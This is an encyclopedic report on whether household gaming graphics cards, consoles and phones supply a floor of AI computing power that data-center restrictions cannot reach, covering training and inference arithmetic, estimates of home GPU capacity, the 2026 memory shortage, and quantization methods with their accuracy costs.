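# Consumer gaming hardware as a source of widely distributed AI computing power

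## What AI models ask of a computer, and the claim about consumer hardware

Consumer hardware means computers sold to households: gaming graphics cards, laptops, desktops, consoles and phones. Many of these machines can run artificial intelligence (AI) models, the stronger ones can adapt them, and groups linked over the internet can help to train new ones. They come up in AI policy because most proposals to slow AI down target data centers, which hold thousands of specialized chips. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from 2026, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. People keep their laptops and phones under this plan. The rules apply to AI chips, the factories that make them and the data centers that house them, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian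 Surveillance State*, a defense of the plan on Astral Codex Ten.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that AI chips are "just somewhat optimized versions of things billions of consumers already own." That remark contains most of what this report calls the floor claim. The argument is that AI chips descend from gaming hardware and still resemble it, and very many people own gaming hardware, so a minimum amount of AI computing power survives any restriction that reaches only data centers.

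History supports the claim that AI chips descend from gaming hardware. In 2018 Nvidia, now the dominant maker of AI chips, was still best known for its PC gaming cards. Fortune (2018) traced the company's newer business in AI and cryptocurrency to those cards, which were fast enough for other heavy arithmetic. Gaming cards and AI chips also remain similar. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study of graphics chips (GPUs) by the think tank IAPS, reports that Nvidia's license for its gaming-card software forbids using the cards in data centers. That restriction would have little point if the cards were not useful there. The study also cites news reports of Chinese workshops that fit gaming cards with better memory for AI work.

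Advocates of differential technological development have the most at stake here. Wikipedia's *Differential technological development* (2006) defines this strategy as reducing the risks of new technologies by influencing the order in which societies develop them, so that harmful ones come later and protective ones sooner. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a forerunner in the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. For AI, the strategy might mean delaying the most advanced systems while funding research on AI safety and on protection against biological threats. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes such a policy and concedes that the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve.

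Selective slowing means slowing some lines of AI work while sparing other uses of computing. Controlling computing power looks like a way to do this, for reasons that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lays out. Large training runs often need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them. Their computing power is easy to measure, and only a few firms can design and make them. A UN brief (2025) also lists computing power as one of the most promising places to check on the developers of frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability of their time.

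The first two of these advantages don't apply to a graphics card in a home computer, because nobody will detect it by its electricity use and its owner already has it. If such cards are enough for the dangerous work, restricting data centers could even mean that dangerous technologies arrive before defenses against them, since it would stop the large developers, including any who build defenses, while everyone else continued. Whether the cards are enough depends on the computing resources the work requires.

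### Parameters, training and inference

A language model consists of a short program and a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. The program splits text into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It combines these lists with the parameters through multiplication and addition, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token that might come next. Then it selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

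Training sets a model's parameters. The computer starts with random values, predicts the next token at every point in a batch of text, and measures the error. It then works backward through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have reduced that error. These corrections, one for each parameter, make up the gradient. The computer shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to the next batch. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses a count of 15 trillion training tokens for the smallest version of Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024.

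Inference is running the finished model to get output from it. The parameters stay fixed, so the computer does only the forward half of the work. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of training that starts from the finished parameters and uses a small set of new text, perhaps to improve the model's legal drafting or to stop it from refusing certain requests.

Llama 3 is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta published its parameters for anyone to download. Meta cannot take back a downloaded copy, and whoever has one can run or fine-tune it without permission. The floor claim depends heavily on files like this, because without them even a fast gaming card would have far less to run. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of training the most recent open-weight models at more than $100 million, none of which the household user pays.

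AI computation is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, with two for the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four for the backward pass. For the small Llama, this gives 6 × 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

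A chip also needs memory to supply the numbers it computes with. Memory size determines whether the model's parameters fit, and memory bandwidth, measured in gigabytes per second, is how fast the chip can read them. When several chips share a job, the links between them determine how fast they can exchange results, and the delay on each message can matter as much as the volume of data.

### The same small model, run and trained

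Each parameter of the small Llama takes two bytes in the common 16-bit format, so the model fills 16 gigabytes (GB). The table compares running it on the RTX 4090, a gaming card Nvidia released in 2022, and on the H100, the data-center chip of the same generation. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) is the source for the H100's speeds. The remaining specifications are Nvidia's, rounded, and the figures in the lower half of the table are calculated by division.

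| | RTX 4090 (gaming) | H100 (data center) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size | 24 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed | about 1,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Arithmetic speed, 16-bit | about 330 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s |
| Tokens per second that memory speed allows | about 60 | about 210 |
| Tokens per second that arithmetic speed allows | about 21,000 | about 62,000 |
| Time to train the model on one chip | about 70 years | about 23 years |

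To write one token, the chip must read all 16 GB of parameters, and it uses each parameter for a single multiplication and addition. That is one FLOP per byte, but the H100 can do 295 FLOPs in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. The gaming card's units are also mostly idle, but the card still writes much faster than anyone reads. The units are idle much less while the chip reads the user's prompt, because it can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel and use each parameter it fetches for many of them.

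Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, expect the mismatch between arithmetic speed and memory speed to grow. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, while their memory speed rose only 17-fold. Data centers reduce the problem by batching, which means answering many users at once so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. A person using a gaming card alone has only one conversation to run, so they can't share the reading this way.

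Memory size is the harder limit. Besides its parameters, a model must store a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token so far. For the small Llama, this cache takes about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens. By Patel and Singh's formula, it would take 17.2 GB at 128,000 tokens, which is more than the parameters take and too much to fit alongside them on a 24 GB card. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs 140 GB for its parameters alone. Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, can reduce that to about 35 GB at four bits with little loss of accuracy. The largest models do not fit on one chip even in a data center, and Ma and Patterson note that these models now need several linked chips for inference alone.

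In training, by contrast, arithmetic is the limit, because the computer processes text in large batches and does many calculations with each parameter it fetches before fetching the next. 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP is a lot of arithmetic. The 23 years and 70 years in the table assume that the chips run at full speed throughout, which no real run achieves.

IAPS estimated that data-center chips would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025 and about five times as fast by 2035. It also estimated that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much. Per dollar, the gaming cards offered three to six times the theoretical performance of data-center chips. They would be the better value if speed per chip were all that counted.

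Training the small Llama in 30 days takes about 280 H100s at full speed, or some 840 gaming cards, and they have to work together. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes different text, and after each batch all the chips average their gradients before any can continue. The gradient has one number per parameter, so it is 16 GB, the same size as the model. Sending it takes a third of a second over a link of 400 gigabits per second, a common speed inside data centers. Over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second, it takes 21 minutes, and 10,000 such exchanges would take almost five months. The problem is worse for models too big for one chip. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that splitting a model across chips requires more frequent communication, because the pieces must pass intermediate results back and forth.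 Engineers can exchange gradients less often or compress them, and the dispute over pooled home computers is mainly about how far these methods can go.

The small Llama is also a modest job by industry standards. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, measured by on-paper rate of 8-bit operations, with a plausible range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. On paper, that fleet could finish the small Llama's training in about seven minutes. Public estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, run to about 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 960 years for one RTX 4090, though OpenAI has never confirmed them. The computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

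Fine-tuning needs little enough computation to do at home. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning the small Llama on ten million tokens, about the length of 75 novels, would take 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The gaming card could do that in under half an hour at full speed, or in an evening at a more realistic speed. Memory is the tighter limit, because training has to store gradients and other records as well as the parameters, but some methods adjust only a small part of the model and so need much less.

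### Three questions inside one claim

The floor claim combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is what consumer hardware can run, which depends on memory and on which parameter files are in circulation. The second is what people can create with it, which depends mostly on memory for a fine-tuned model, and on total FLOP and the links between machines for a new model. The third is what a restriction on data centers can still achieve while all this hardware exists, which depends heavily on whether the aim is to stop the next frontier model or to stop the misuse of models already downloaded. Proof that a floor exists for inference does not establish one for training.

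The 2026 post *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a number of FLOP or H100-equivalents below which training runs are too small to police. On this view, a restriction works as long as dangerous runs stay above that point.

The strongest proponents of the floor claim argue that home hardware makes it impossible to slow AI selectively, because the chips are general-purpose, there are too many owners to inspect, and better methods keep lowering the computing power needed for a given ability. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* concludes from the amount of existing hardware that a full crackdown on AI would take orders of magnitude more force than a partial one.

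Their opponents say that home hardware matters only for the spread of smaller models, because a frontier model needs more chips and much faster links than anyone could assemble from households. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of AI chips with built-in compliance checks, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think that training very powerful models across home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible" and that an international agreement could probably exempt gaming cards.

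## How much AI computing power sits in homes

No company or government counts the computing power in people's homes. The research group Epoch AI estimates sales of AI chips but leaves out Nvidia's gaming cards, although it notes that some people in AI use them. Home computing power has to be estimated by multiplying the number of graphics cards in use by the speed of an average card. The result depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic used to measure that speed.

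### The number of cards and their average speed

Makers shipped about 44.8 million desktop graphics cards in 2025, according to figures from the market-research firm Jon Peddie Research cited in IT之家's *JPR 报告 2026Q3 全球桌面独显出货量* (2026), a Chinese news report. Gaming laptops add to this. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped about 6.1 million laptop chips in the second quarter of 2026, about half the number of desktop cards shipped by all makers. If the same ratio held in 2025, desktop cards and Nvidia laptop chips together totaled about 67 million that year.

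Estimates of how many years of sales are still in use are mostly guesswork. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) assumed an average life of six years, with three years for the low end of its range, calling both guesses "highly speculative." At the 2025 rate, three years of sales come to 200 million cards and six years to 400 million. The 400 million figure is almost certainly too high, because sales were lower for most of the preceding years. Lilly (2026), in *Desktop GPU Shipments Surge To 4-Year High*, notes that no quarter between early 2022 and the middle of 2026 exceeded 12.02 million desktop cards. Some cards also went to offices or have since broken.

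Company statements tend to support the lower number. Nvidia said in January 2024 that more than 100 million PCs and workstations had its RTX cards, the line with dedicated AI circuits. Valve counted 132 million monthly users of its online game store, Steam, in 2021. A central estimate of 200 million cards seems reasonable, with a range of 150 to 400 million.

The best source on speed is Valve's monthly survey of its users' hardware. The Geek's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam. RTX 3060 потеряла лидерство*, a Russian report on the November 2026 results, gives shares for eight cards. The speeds beside them are rounded peak rates from Nvidia's specifications. Two more chips are included for comparison.

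| Chip | Share of surveyed PCs | 32-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 3.91% | 30 | 240 |
| RTX 3060 | 3.74% | 13 | 100 |
| RTX 4060, laptop | 3.61% | 12 | 95 |
| RTX 4060, desktop | 3.44% | 15 | 120 |
| RTX 3050 | 3.26% | 9 | 70 |
| RTX 5060 | 3.20% | 19 | 150 |
| GTX 1650 | 2.41% | 3 | no AI circuits |
| RTX 5080 | 1.84% | 56 | 450 |
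| RTX 4090 | | 83 | 660 |
| H100 (data center) | | 67 | 1,980 |

Weighted by their shares, the eight gaming cards average 18 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits. They make up a quarter of the surveyed machines. The rest include some faster cards, such as the RTX 4090, many slower ones, and PCs with only the modest graphics unit built into their main processor. Steam users are also probably more interested in games than the average owner of a graphics card. An average of 15 trillion FLOP/s, with a range of 10 to 20 trillion, allows for these differences.

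The survey is voluntary and its results fluctuate from month to month. According to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), the share of machines with 24 gigabytes (GB) of video memory fell from 5.4% to 2.3% between October and November, while the share with 8 GB rose by eight points. More than half the owners of 24 GB cards can't have got rid of them in a month, so either the mix of respondents or the way Valve sorts the answers must have changed. Schroth (2026) implies in *November Steam Survey* that swings in the number of Simplified Chinese users moved some earlier results. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) also lists the RTX 5070 at 3.68% of all systems rather than the 3.91% published elsewhere, probably because the higher figure covers only Windows machines. Such small differences hardly affect the total, but the count of 24 GB cards, which matter most for AI, could be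 off by a factor of two.

### Why the choice of unit matters so much

The H100 is slower than an RTX 4090 at 32-bit arithmetic but three times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, and games need that accuracy to place objects in a scene. Language models can use much less precise numbers, which is why quantization works. An 8-bit multiplier takes up far less of a chip than a 32-bit one, so a chip designed mainly for AI can fit many more of them.

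Lower-precision arithmetic speeds up Nvidia's H100 much more than its gaming cards. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes the RTX 4090 eight times as fast and the H100 about thirty times as fast. The RTX 4090 is therefore as fast as 1.2 H100s at 32 bits but only a third as fast as one H100 at 8 bits. Nearly all of this gap comes from the step from 32 to 16 bits, which speeds up the H100 about fifteenfold and the RTX 4090 fourfold. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed of both, so the comparison is the same at either precision.

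Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speed, on the grounds that AI developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference and the major labs also train with them. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The same unit suits home hardware if the question is about AI rather than graphics.

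### The estimate

Two hundred million cards at 15 trillion FLOP/s each provide 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to 45 million H100s at 32 bits. At 8 bits, the same cards can do 2.4 × 10²² operations per second, equal to 12 million H100s. The 8-bit figure is slightly too high because it assumes that every card has AI circuits, and the GTX line and many AMD cards have none.

Other home devices are harder to count because nothing like the Steam survey covers them. The lower three rows of this table are guesses based on round numbers of devices in use and typical chip speeds, and each could be off by a factor of two or three.

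| Device | Number in use | 32-bit total, in H100s | 8-bit total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards in PCs and laptops | 200 million | 45 million | 12 million |
| PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series consoles | 120 million | 18 million | 1 million |
| Macs | 100 million | 6 million | 1 million |
| Phones | 4 billion | 30 million | 10 million |

Phones come close to gaming cards in total 8-bit arithmetic speed, because there are so many of them and recent ones have small AI processors. But they are the least useful of these machines. Most have only a few gigabytes of memory, shared with the operating system and other apps, and they soon get hot and drain their batteries when computing at full speed. Sony and Microsoft control which software runs on their consoles. Macs add little to total arithmetic speed, though some have far more memory for a model than any gaming card.

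For graphics cards alone, the ranges for number and average speed give 6 to 32 million H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, or 22 to 119 million at 32-bit. Switching from 8-bit to 32-bit changes the result by a factor of 3.7, compared with 2.7 for the number of cards and 2 for their average speed. The extremes of each range are unlikely, because a count of 400 million assumes that many people still use old, slow cards, which would lower the average speed.

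### Data centers have overtaken homes

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated it at about 20 million. The May figure is higher mostly because it covers chips sold through the end of 2025. The same article estimates that about 16 million had been sold by the end of September. New chips take time to install. If installation took three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it took six, about 12 million were.

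At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the 20 million in data centers would become about 50 million by the end of 2026, and the home stock of 12 million would equal about a quarter of that. The comparison uses the end of 2026 because the home figure relies on a survey from November 2026. Epoch AI found that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but growth has since slowed a little. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit capacity between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

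Measured by 32-bit performance, home graphics cards probably have more total computing power than AI chips. Recent AI chips gained most of their speed at low precision, so 50 million H100-equivalents might do the 32-bit work of only 25 million H100s, while the home cards would match 45 million. The claim that homes hold most of the world's computing power therefore depends on a measure that AI developers have largely stopped using.

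In April 2023, AI Impacts estimated the combined capacity of all the world's graphics chips and Google's TPUs at 3.98 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range from 1.41 × 10²¹ to 7.77 × 10²¹. Google's chips made up less than 1% of the total. AI Impacts multiplied yearly spending on graphics chips, taken from market reports, by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought each year, then removed the chips likely to have failed. The spending figures probably included graphics units built into other processors. In December 2024, AI Impacts added a warning that the numbers likely reflect peak speeds, which real work seldom reaches.

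In early 2023, it was fair to picture a world full of scattered graphics chips. Epoch AI's sales table shows only about 400,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips sold from the start of 2022 to March 2023. Even at 8-bit precision, home cards must have had many times that computing power. The AI chip total for the end of 2025 is about fifty times as high, while sales of gaming cards have stayed within a fairly narrow range.

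Home cards differ from AI chips in ownership as much as in quantity. Perhaps 200 million people in nearly every country own home cards. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a rule that applied to those five American companies would cover most of it. The United States received 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

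Counting operations also makes home cards look better than they are, because it ignores memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI, where Li works, has built a second measure for inference that includes both. It counts how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this measure, data-center capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, not 2.6-fold, and one of Nvidia's GB300 chips equals eight H200s, the model that followed the H100. However, when Epoch AI checked the measure by running the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output.

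Nearly all home cards would have too little memory for such a request. Even the small Llama would need about 35 GB for a cache of that length, plus memory for the model itself. Home cards can do shorter jobs with smaller models, so their value on this measure depends almost entirely on the size of the job.

### From paper capacity to usable capacity

At least three quarters of gaming graphics cards have too little memory for anything but small models. In the November survey, 35% of machines had 8 GB of video memory and 21% had 12 GB. Another 17% had 16 GB and 2% had 24 GB, which together represent about 39 million of the 200 million cards. Because these cards are also faster, they provide perhaps two fifths of the total computing speed, or 5 million H100-equivalents.

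Owners use these cards for games, and their computers are off or in use for part of the day. If the cards did AI work for eight hours a night, the 5 million would average out to about 1.6 million, which is still close to OpenAI's 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Electricity is a smaller obstacle for each owner than for all the machines combined. A gaming PC under load draws about 250 watts, so running it eight hours a night uses 2 kilowatt-hours. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs around 40 cents a night, or nearly $150 a year. All 200 million machines running together would draw 50 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that the chips in its January total draw just over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, and that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. Per H100-equivalent, the homes would use about three times as much electricity as the data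 centers.

Counting only the owners who would agree to take part reduces the total by far more. Folding@home, which asks people to lend their computers to medical research, had a few hundred thousand graphics cards at its peak in the spring of 2020, well under 1% of those in use. If 1% of the owners of large cards lent them for eight hours a night, they would supply about 16,000 H100-equivalents, compared with around 300,000 at Colossus 1, a single data center in Memphis.

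Payment could persuade more owners to contribute. Cryptocurrency miners ran gaming cards around the clock for years when the coins earned more than the power cost. If payment persuaded one in ten owners of large cards to do the same for AI, the pool would reach 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 1 and nearly a third of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Slow home connections would make much of that pool unusable for training. The usable total therefore runs from the tens of thousands to the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, and what owners would agree to is much more uncertain than how many cards exist.

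None of this limits a household that runs a model for itself, because the household needs only a card with enough memory. The count of 39 million larger cards is therefore the more useful figure for private use, while the total in H100-equivalents matters for projects that try to pool home machines.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The same few companies, chiefly Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make the memory for gaming cards and AI chips. AI demand took so much of their output in 2026 that memory became scarce and prices rose across the computer market. Gamers at first bought more. Tom's Hardware reported sales of 12.5 million desktop cards in the second quarter, the most since early 2022, despite record prices. Sales of expensive cards rose along with their prices. Jon Peddie, who heads the firm behind these figures, thought people were hurrying to buy before prices rose further. He also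 blamed the war in Iran for the increases.

The rush did not last. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, reports that 11.2 million cards shipped in the third quarter, while shipments of data-center boards rose by 29%. The third quarter is normally a good one, according to Peddie (2026) in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*. Sales of desktop cards were down 6.6% from a year earlier. IT之家 attributes the fall to the cost of memory, a lack of new models, and buyers having already made their purchases in the preceding year. Because of that early buying, part of the fall would have happened even without the shortage.

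Jon Peddie Research expects yearly shipments to fall to 33.6 million by 2028, a quarter below 2025. Whether they fall that far depends partly on how long memory stays scarce, and forecasts of that differ. *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН, cites one analyst firm that expects memory prices to drop sharply in mid-2027. Earlier predictions were that the shortage would last until at least 2028, and SK Hynix has spoken of 2030.

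The home stock can keep growing even if sales fall, because a new card is usually much faster than the one it replaces. Shipments in 2028, including laptops, might total 50 million. If each new card runs at 20 trillion FLOP/s and replaces one that ran at 10 trillion, the stock would gain 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s a year, about a sixth of its current size. It would gain less if the shortage led makers to sell slower cards or owners to put off upgrades. Memory per card may stop rising for a while, since memory is the expensive part, and the Steam survey is too noisy to show whether this has already happened.

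The lower bound on home computing power is probably still rising, but slowly. If data centers kept up their 2.6-fold yearly growth, home cards would go from being equivalent to about a quarter of the data-center stock at the end of 2026 to about a tenth a year later.

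## Fitting a large language model onto a graphics card

An owner can work out what a graphics card will run, and how fast, from two formulas. One gives the memory that a model needs:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + cache

The other gives the highest speed at which the machine can write:

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ bytes read per token

The key-value cache holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer of the model, so it grows in proportion to the length of the text. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives the growth per token as 2 × layers × width × bits per number, where width is the count of numbers that represent one token inside the model. CodeLlama 7B, a programming model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so each token adds half a megabyte at 16 bits. After 100,000 tokens the cache takes 50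 GB, according to *PackKV* (2025), while the parameters take 14 GB. Most newer models share keys and values within each layer, which is why the small Llama needs only a quarter as much per token.

The speed formula gives an upper limit, and good software gets fairly close to it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) describes a test of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on Nvidia's L4, a small data-center card of the RTX 4090's generation. The card reads memory at 300 GB/s and the model takes up about 15 GB, so the limit is about 19.5 tokens per second. The card reached about 16 tokens per second, or 82% of the limit.

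### A 32-billion-parameter model on two gaming cards

The RTX 5090, which replaced the RTX 4090 in 2025 as Nvidia's fastest gaming card, has 32 GB of memory in place of 24 and reads about 1,800 GB/s in place of 1,000. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the formulas give these results:

| Bits per parameter | Size of parameters | RTX 4090 (24 GB) | RTX 5090 (32 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 GB | does not fit | does not fit |
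| 8 | 32 GB | does not fit | no room for the cache |
| 4 | 16 GB | 8 GB to spare, up to 60 tokens per second | 16 GB to spare, up to 110 tokens per second |

Only the 4-bit version fits on either card. The remaining memory limits how long a text the model can process. A typical model of this size has 64 layers, each of which stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every token, so at 16 bits its cache grows by about a quarter of a megabyte per token. The RTX 4090 has room for about 30,000 tokens and the RTX 5090 for about 60,000, though a little less in practice because the display and other programs also use memory.

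The chip also rereads the whole cache for each new token, so it generates text more slowly as a conversation gets longer. With 8 GB of cache, the RTX 4090 reads 24 GB per token, and its maximum speed falls from 60 tokens per second to about 40. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the cache limits speed more than the size of the model does when texts are long.

### A trillion parameters, 32 billion at a time

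A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest part of each layer with many small blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. All the parameters must be in memory, but the chip reads only the active ones for each token. A model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, takes up 2,000 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 1,000 GB at 8 and 500 GB at 4. At 4 bits, the chip reads 16 GB per token, the same as for the 32-billion-parameter model in the table.

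If a 500 GB model sat entirely in video memory, an RTX 5090 could generate up to 110 tokens per second, but holding the model would take sixteen such cards. Ordinary memory is cheaper and far slower. *FreeToken* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of about 50 GB/s in older PCs and 80 to 90 GB/s in newer ones, which limits the model to three to five tokens per second, about as fast as a person reads. Home PCs rarely accept more than 256 GB of ordinary memory, so half of the model would have to stay on disk. A good solid-state drive reads 7 GB/s, and at that speed a token takes more than two seconds. The open-weight Kimi K3 is a real model of about this size, at 594 GB, and *FreeToken* leaves it off its list of models for home machines.

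### How quantization works

Both formulas depend on the number of bits, so it matters how few a model needs. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, for example the whole numbers from −8 to 7. To store a group of parameters in this form, the software picks a scale factor *s*, divides each parameter *x* by it and rounds to the nearest whole number, *q* = round(*x*/*s*). When the chip needs the parameter, it multiplies the stored number by the scale factor to get an approximation, *s* × *q*. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller version, which cuts off values outside the range and adds an offset for groups that do not center on zero.

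If a group of parameters contains 0.031, −0.104, 0.067 and 0.14, a scale factor of 0.02 turns the largest into 7 and the others into 2, −5 and 3, which come back as 0.04, −0.10 and 0.06. No error is larger than 0.01, half the scale factor. If the largest value were 1.4 instead of 0.14, the scale factor would have to rise to 0.2 to fit it, and the other three would become 0, −1 and 0. Two parameters would be rounded to zero, and the third would come back as −0.2, nearly double its original size.

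A few large values cause most of the error in quantization. The simplest remedy is to give each small group of parameters, often 32 or 128, its own scale factor, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its group. A 16-bit scale factor for every 32 parameters adds half a bit per parameter. Overhead like this makes real files somewhat larger than the formula predicts. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives 38 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, compared with 35 GB from the formula.

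A model's intermediate results, called activations, also have outliers. LLM.int8(), a 2022 method, handled them by computing the few columns with very large activations at 16 bits and everything else at 8 bits. *On the Quantization Robustness of Diffusion Language Models in Coding Benchmarks* (2026) lists it among the early work that let one card run models that had previously needed several cards.

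GPTQ, also from 2022, made 4 bits per parameter practical. It is designed to preserve each layer's output, even if some individual parameters end up further from their original values. The software runs sample text through the model and estimates how strongly an error in each parameter would change the layer's output. Then it rounds a few parameters at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error so far.

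AWQ followed in 2023. A rounding error affects the output in proportion to the activation that multiplies it, so AWQ finds the columns of parameters that large activations multiply. It multiplies those columns by some number before rounding and divides the activations by the same number. If the group's scale factor stays the same, doubling the columns halves the error they add to the output.

GPTQ and AWQ both compress a trained model using a modest amount of sample text, and the choice of text matters. Lian and colleagues used GPTQ to cut Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, to 3 bits. The compressed model averaged 28% on their tests when the sample was Wikipedia text and 65% when it was mathematical reasoning written by Qwen3-4B itself.

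Developers now also train models to work at low precision. In quantization-aware training, the computer rounds the parameters during the forward pass, as a home machine will, but applies the corrections to a full-precision copy. The parameters gradually settle on values that still work after rounding. A model that Lian and colleagues trained this way scored 68% on the same tests, higher than with any method that rounds after training but below the full-precision model's 73%.

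Some developers publish the low-precision version of a model as the official one. DeepSeek released the experts of its V4-Flash model in a 4-bit format, so a home user who downloads them runs the same parameters as a data center. Osman (2026) notes in the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier* that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra went through its main training in NVFP4. Nvidia's RTX 50 cards can calculate directly with this 4-bit format. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested NVFP4 on those cards and found that it gave 1.6 times the output of 16-bit numbers, with a 2–4% loss in quality.

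### What the missing bits cost

Quantizing a model to 8 bits barely reduces its performance. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that the better 8-bit methods stayed within 2.5% of full-precision performance in most cases. Its 4-bit results varied with the method and the task, and larger models lost less performance than smaller ones.

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) tracks one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, as its numerical precision is progressively reduced. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of multi-step school math problems.

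| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4% | 61.4% | 49.1% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K | 56.8% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

MMLU has four choices per question, so 24% is about what guessing would score. Accuracy on the math problems drops earlier and further, probably because one wrong step spoils all the later ones.

Accuracy does not always collapse at 3 bits. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) covers the formats of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, on the chat version of the same Llama. The model's GSM8K score fell only from 77.6% to between 68.3% and 74.1%, depending on the 3-bit format. These formats keep some of the numbers at higher precision, so they average roughly 3.6 to 4.3 bits despite the "3-bit" label.

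Reducing precision hurts hard reasoning the most. Lian and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME, a competition of 30 difficult math problems. It solved 77% of them at full precision, 73% with GPTQ at 4 bits and 80% with AWQ at 4 bits. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so these differences mean little. Plain rounding to 4 bits cut its score to 50%, however, and the four methods tested at 3 bits scored between 20% and 63%. The larger Qwen3-30B lost at most one problem at 4 bits. Both models' scores on general tests barely changed. Scores on tool use, in which a model calls other programs over several turns, also fell at 3 bits, from 52% to 31% for Qwen3-4B and from 56% to 47% for Qwen3-30B.

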